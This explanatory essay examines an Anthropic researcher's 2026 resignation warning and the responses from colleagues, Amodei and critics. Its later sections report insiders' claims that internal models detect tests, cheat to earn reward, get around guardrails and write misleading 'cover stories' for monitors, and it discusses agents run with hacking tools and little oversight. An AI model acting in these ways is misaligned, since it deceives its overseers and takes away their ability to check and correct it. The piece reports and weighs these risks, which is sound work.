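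Amrith Ramkumar, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who interviewed Coxon before he posted, said that Coxon "wasn't knocking Anthropic". In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), Ramkumar said Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Within a few months, Coxon had concluded that no company could develop AI safely while competing with other companies and with China. He wanted governments to step in, and ideally the United States, China and other large economies to agree on a slowdown.

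Drawing on his daily work, he told Mills that models "know when they're being tested", and that this had gone from science fiction to "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He was confirming similar findings that Anthropic had already published. He also said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that helped people justify pushing ahead. This was his most specific criticism of the atmosphere inside a company, and a risk report would not include it.

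He told the *Journal* that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. He added that people in the labs now commonly talk about "crunch time" and "endgame".

### Sorting out the disputed details

Coxon resigned on a Tuesday, though Fox Business says Sunday and Nolan says Monday. News reports also disagree on other basic facts about him.

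How long Coxon worked at Anthropic matters more, because a very short stay would make him a weaker witness. He said he was there for four months. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a *Daily Caller* report that he joined in July, which would make his stay ten weeks at most, and mentions critics who say it was six weeks.

Coxon's figure of four months fits better with his other statements. He put the first vesting date for Anthropic's staff at six months and said he left two months before it. Someone who joined in July would have left roughly four months before it. Ramkumar's statement that Coxon had changed companies "a few months ago" also fits, though Ramkumar presumably got that from Coxon. Four months is therefore the best available figure, but it rests on Coxon's word. On any of these figures, he spent most of his three years at OpenAI.

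Coxon worked on the pretraining team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), and CNN described him as relatively junior. People who do pretraining see early how fast models are improving, so he was well placed to judge that pace, but less so to judge the alignment work, which other teams do. California's AI safety law might not have protected someone in his job who reported concerns to the state.

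Coxon's finances were more complicated than most coverage suggested. He gave up all his Anthropic equity, and told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still holds equity in OpenAI, so Ramkumar was wrong to say that Coxon no longer had "skin in the game". The OpenAI equity is a poor explanation for what he wrote. In theory, it could become more valuable if his warning drove customers away from Anthropic, but he was harder on OpenAI's staff than on Anthropic's, and a ban on improving models would hurt both companies.

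Coxon also planned the announcement. The *Journal* published its interview 18 minutes before his first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to the blogger paddo. This looks more like an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and holds it until an agreed time, than the coordinated campaign sceptics took it for. The timing shows that he wanted as many people as possible to hear him, but it has no bearing on whether he was right. Some critics also claimed to have found links to fellowships that safety advocates fund. The blogger considered those claims less well supported, but noted that nobody had answered them.

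### Hubinger, Marks and Benton

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied on X. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that progress toward one was not clearly on track.

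CNN's *‘Gambling with our lives’* got Hubinger's estimate backwards, reporting that he thought the chance was under 10%, and local news sites reprinted the error. The estimate was Hubinger's alone, but the *News Hour* presenter attributed a 10% estimate to Coxon, who hadn't given one.

"Within the next decade" runs to 2036, whereas Coxon wrote about the end of this decade. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of catastrophe within the first t years would be

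1 − 0.9^(t ÷ 10),

or about 3–4% by the end of the decade. Hubinger probably doesn't spread it evenly, since he expects the danger to come from one development. In a follow-up post he explained that he thought the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic's latest risk report said. He was worried about superintelligence "arising from recursive self-improvement", which was happening faster than the company had expected.

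Hubinger endorsed less of the thread than many headlines implied. He confirmed that people at Anthropic fear extinction and that they have no finished plan for superintelligence. He did not say that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and his phrase "trying its best" suggests he doesn't think it was. Some reports also overstated his role. Hopkins, for example, called him Coxon's boss, although Coxon worked in pretraining and Hubinger leads alignment research.

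He labelled the 10% as personal, but used "we" when he said a plan was missing. The statement about the plan is the more valuable part of his reply because he knows the state of Anthropic's alignment plans from his job, whereas a probability of extinction is a judgement that others can't check. He also made that statement while the company was preparing to sell shares and had good reason to sound confident.

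Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, posted a longer reply, saying he spoke in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as adding that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan, he said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In his view, researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs ...".

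If Marks is right that senior staff tend to be more worried, it is harder to dismiss Coxon as a junior employee who got scared. But Marks was reporting an impression and had not surveyed staff. People who fear AI may also be more likely to join Anthropic, stay and get promoted, so senior staff could be more worried even if they knew nothing alarming that others didn't. Marks's account of why companies continue supports Coxon's, and he added commercial pressure, which Coxon had left out of his description of Anthropic.

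Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The article describes Benton as an Anthropic safety researcher, but he had left in late August. So two current employees and one former colleague backed Coxon in public, and the former colleague was no longer risking his job by doing so.

### What the company said

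Anthropic's first response came when CNN asked for comment and the company pointed to Hubinger's follow-up post about present models, Gold and colleagues reported. That was the more reassuring of his two posts, but it also sent reporters to an employee who had just said publicly that there was no plan for superintelligence.

A later version of the article by Gold and colleagues includes two company statements. In one, a spokesperson said Anthropic had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and risks, and was building models with "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". This is probably true, but it doesn't address Coxon's claim that even the best in the industry was not good enough.

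Anthropic's other statement, from 9 September, said the world would benefit if companies found a "lawful, verifiable way" to pace "how we release powerful models". This was more of a concession, and it came three days before Amodei published his first essay on pacing. But the statement covers only releases, while Coxon and Hubinger were worried about AI improving itself, which could happen without a release.

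None of these responses disputed Coxon's account or attacked him. That is to Anthropic's credit, and it fits the company's written promise not to stop former staff from raising safety concerns. It was also the only sensible course once Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, had agreed with him, because calling the warning absurd would have meant contradicting Hubinger too.

### Where Amodei agreed

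Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo.

| Question | Coxon | Amodei |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How bad could AI be? | It could kill everyone by the end of the decade | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (2025), with no date |
| Is self-improving AI dangerous? | Yes, and both companies are racing towards it | Yes, and companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all" |
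| Should capabilities stop improving? | Perhaps, under a temporary ban | No, but they should improve more slowly |
| Who should decide? | Not a private company on its own | Each company for now, with outside evaluators watching, and then governments |
| What about other countries? | Coordinate to prevent a global race | Coordinate as far as each side can verify, and keep ahead of China |
| What should worried researchers do? | Call for different conditions | Work for a careful company that can raise standards elsewhere |

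paddo concluded that Amodei had accepted the diagnosis and "prescribed the opposite", and that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". The first claim is too strong. Coxon wrote only that a ban might be necessary, and he seems to have welcomed pacing agreements between American companies, which is roughly what Amodei proposed. They are further apart on what to do if such agreements fail. Coxon would then consider stopping, while Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable.

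Coxon and Amodei disagree most about who should decide in the meantime. Coxon complained that a few private companies were making the choice for everyone. In September, Amodei offered to let outsiders watch but gave them no veto. He moved closer to Coxon's position in November, when he asked Congress to let the government block a company's training runs. Anthropic still sets its own pace until Congress grants that power.

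Anthropic has since postponed a training run, paused general releases of new frontier models and moved staff to safety work, which counts against the claim that nothing changed. Without more evidence, Coxon can't be given much credit for this, because Anthropic was already moving in this direction. Its founders had signed the letter on pacing in July, and METR's evaluators had started work there on 12 August. The thread may have made it harder for the company to delay slowing down, but outsiders can't measure that effect.

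### Does the episode tell us anything about the danger?

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. Lichtenberg reported that Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic about 1 million. Reach is not a measure of credibility, since Coxon's post drew about 28 times as many views as Leike's resignation even though Leike was far more senior.

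Lichtenberg offers two other explanations for the numbers. One is that the public had turned against the AI industry in the meantime. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey around the time of the thread, 64% of people said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. The other is an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so neither the size of the audience nor the politicians' responses within two days are evidence of whether the warning was true. Senator Ted Cruz was among those who responded, calling the risk "scary as hell".

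Zvi Mowshowitz described the replies from insiders as a preference cascade, in which people who already hold a view privately admit to it once somebody else has. This seems right for Hubinger and Marks. Anthropic had been warning of catastrophe since 2023, and it's hard to believe that the head of its alignment research arrived at his estimate because a thread was popular. So the replies are good evidence of what people at Anthropic think. The term "availability cascade" better describes what happened among the millions of readers who had no such view beforehand.

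The fact that insiders hold this belief does not make it correct. The Next Web noted that a personal probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement, and that many serious researchers give far lower figures. The three insiders also read the same papers, see the same test results and chose the same employer, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be. But researchers outside Anthropic share the worry. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems.

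Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but said it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. Both points are reasonable. Insiders are worth listening to mainly because they have access that outsiders lack, which is also why outsiders can't check their warnings.

The computer scientist Cal Newport objected to the substance of the warning. In Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the danger comes from a narrow kind of system, an agent with four features:

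- it has hacking tools
- its language model has no guardrails
- few or no checks limit what it may do
- it runs for days without supervision

Such an agent is a program that runs a simple loop: it prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out and reports the result. Newport wrote that millions of programmers use milder versions every day, and that OpenAI had scanned tens of millions of records of its coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. He argued that companies could therefore stop building the dangerous kind with almost no loss of revenue. He suspects they continue because they believe superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it, a belief he regards as closer to a religion than a business plan.

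This describes the summer's hacking incidents well, since the filters were off and people had set the agents hacking exercises. It doesn't answer Hubinger, who said in his follow-up that he meant superintelligence from recursive self-improvement, not today's agents. Newport's reply to that is that the abilities of language models are too uneven for agents built on them to become superintelligent. This was easier to argue in September than it is now, because by late November an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. A system can do that and still fail at ordinary tasks, so unevenness remains a fair point, but it is a weak reason to rule out superintelligence.

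He is also too optimistic about revenue. Much of what Anthropic sells is long-running agents that need little supervision, and it also uses them to write its own code. Removing the agents' hacking tools would cost a company little, but giving up their independence would be very expensive.

Forlini (2026) made a more practical complaint, that Coxon didn't answer "the most essential question: What are we supposed to do about it?" Coxon's thread predicted possible extinction within four years, but he addressed his requests to governments and to researchers at the companies. He didn't suggest anything ordinary readers could do.

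### Fears about unreleased models

Eleven weeks later, the worry had spread well beyond three people. On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates said both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

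The sources said that as models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn the reward in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safety guardrails. They also described a problem with monitoring: the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

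Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. In September, Coxon had said almost the opposite, that executives were privately more frightened than they sounded. The two accounts could both be true if they describe different executives, or if the same executives' views changed after a share sale.

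Axios's sources were anonymous, and some worked outside the two companies. Axios didn't say how many were at Anthropic or which company's models had done what, and "many employees" could mean dozens or thousands. But if the claim about cover stories applies to Anthropic's models, it is more serious than anything in Coxon's thread. Anthropic's August risk report depended on its models lacking strong covert capabilities, and a model that writes false reasoning for its overseers would undermine that premise.

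An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of models as well as what it releases. The spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that Anthropic "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", citing a delay in pretraining to allow for more security work.

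This was a better answer than the ones in September. It accepted that the danger begins before release, which the September statement on pacing had left out. It also rejected the most convenient solution, which would have let Anthropic keep using its strongest models for research while the public saw nothing. It did not deny that employees were afraid or that the models had been hard to control.

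The steps Amodei announced six days later only partly addressed these fears. The employees in the Axios report mainly feared a model that deceives the people in charge of it. Amodei paused general releases to improve misuse filters, but better filters do little about that kind of deception. He also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, which came closer to addressing their concern.
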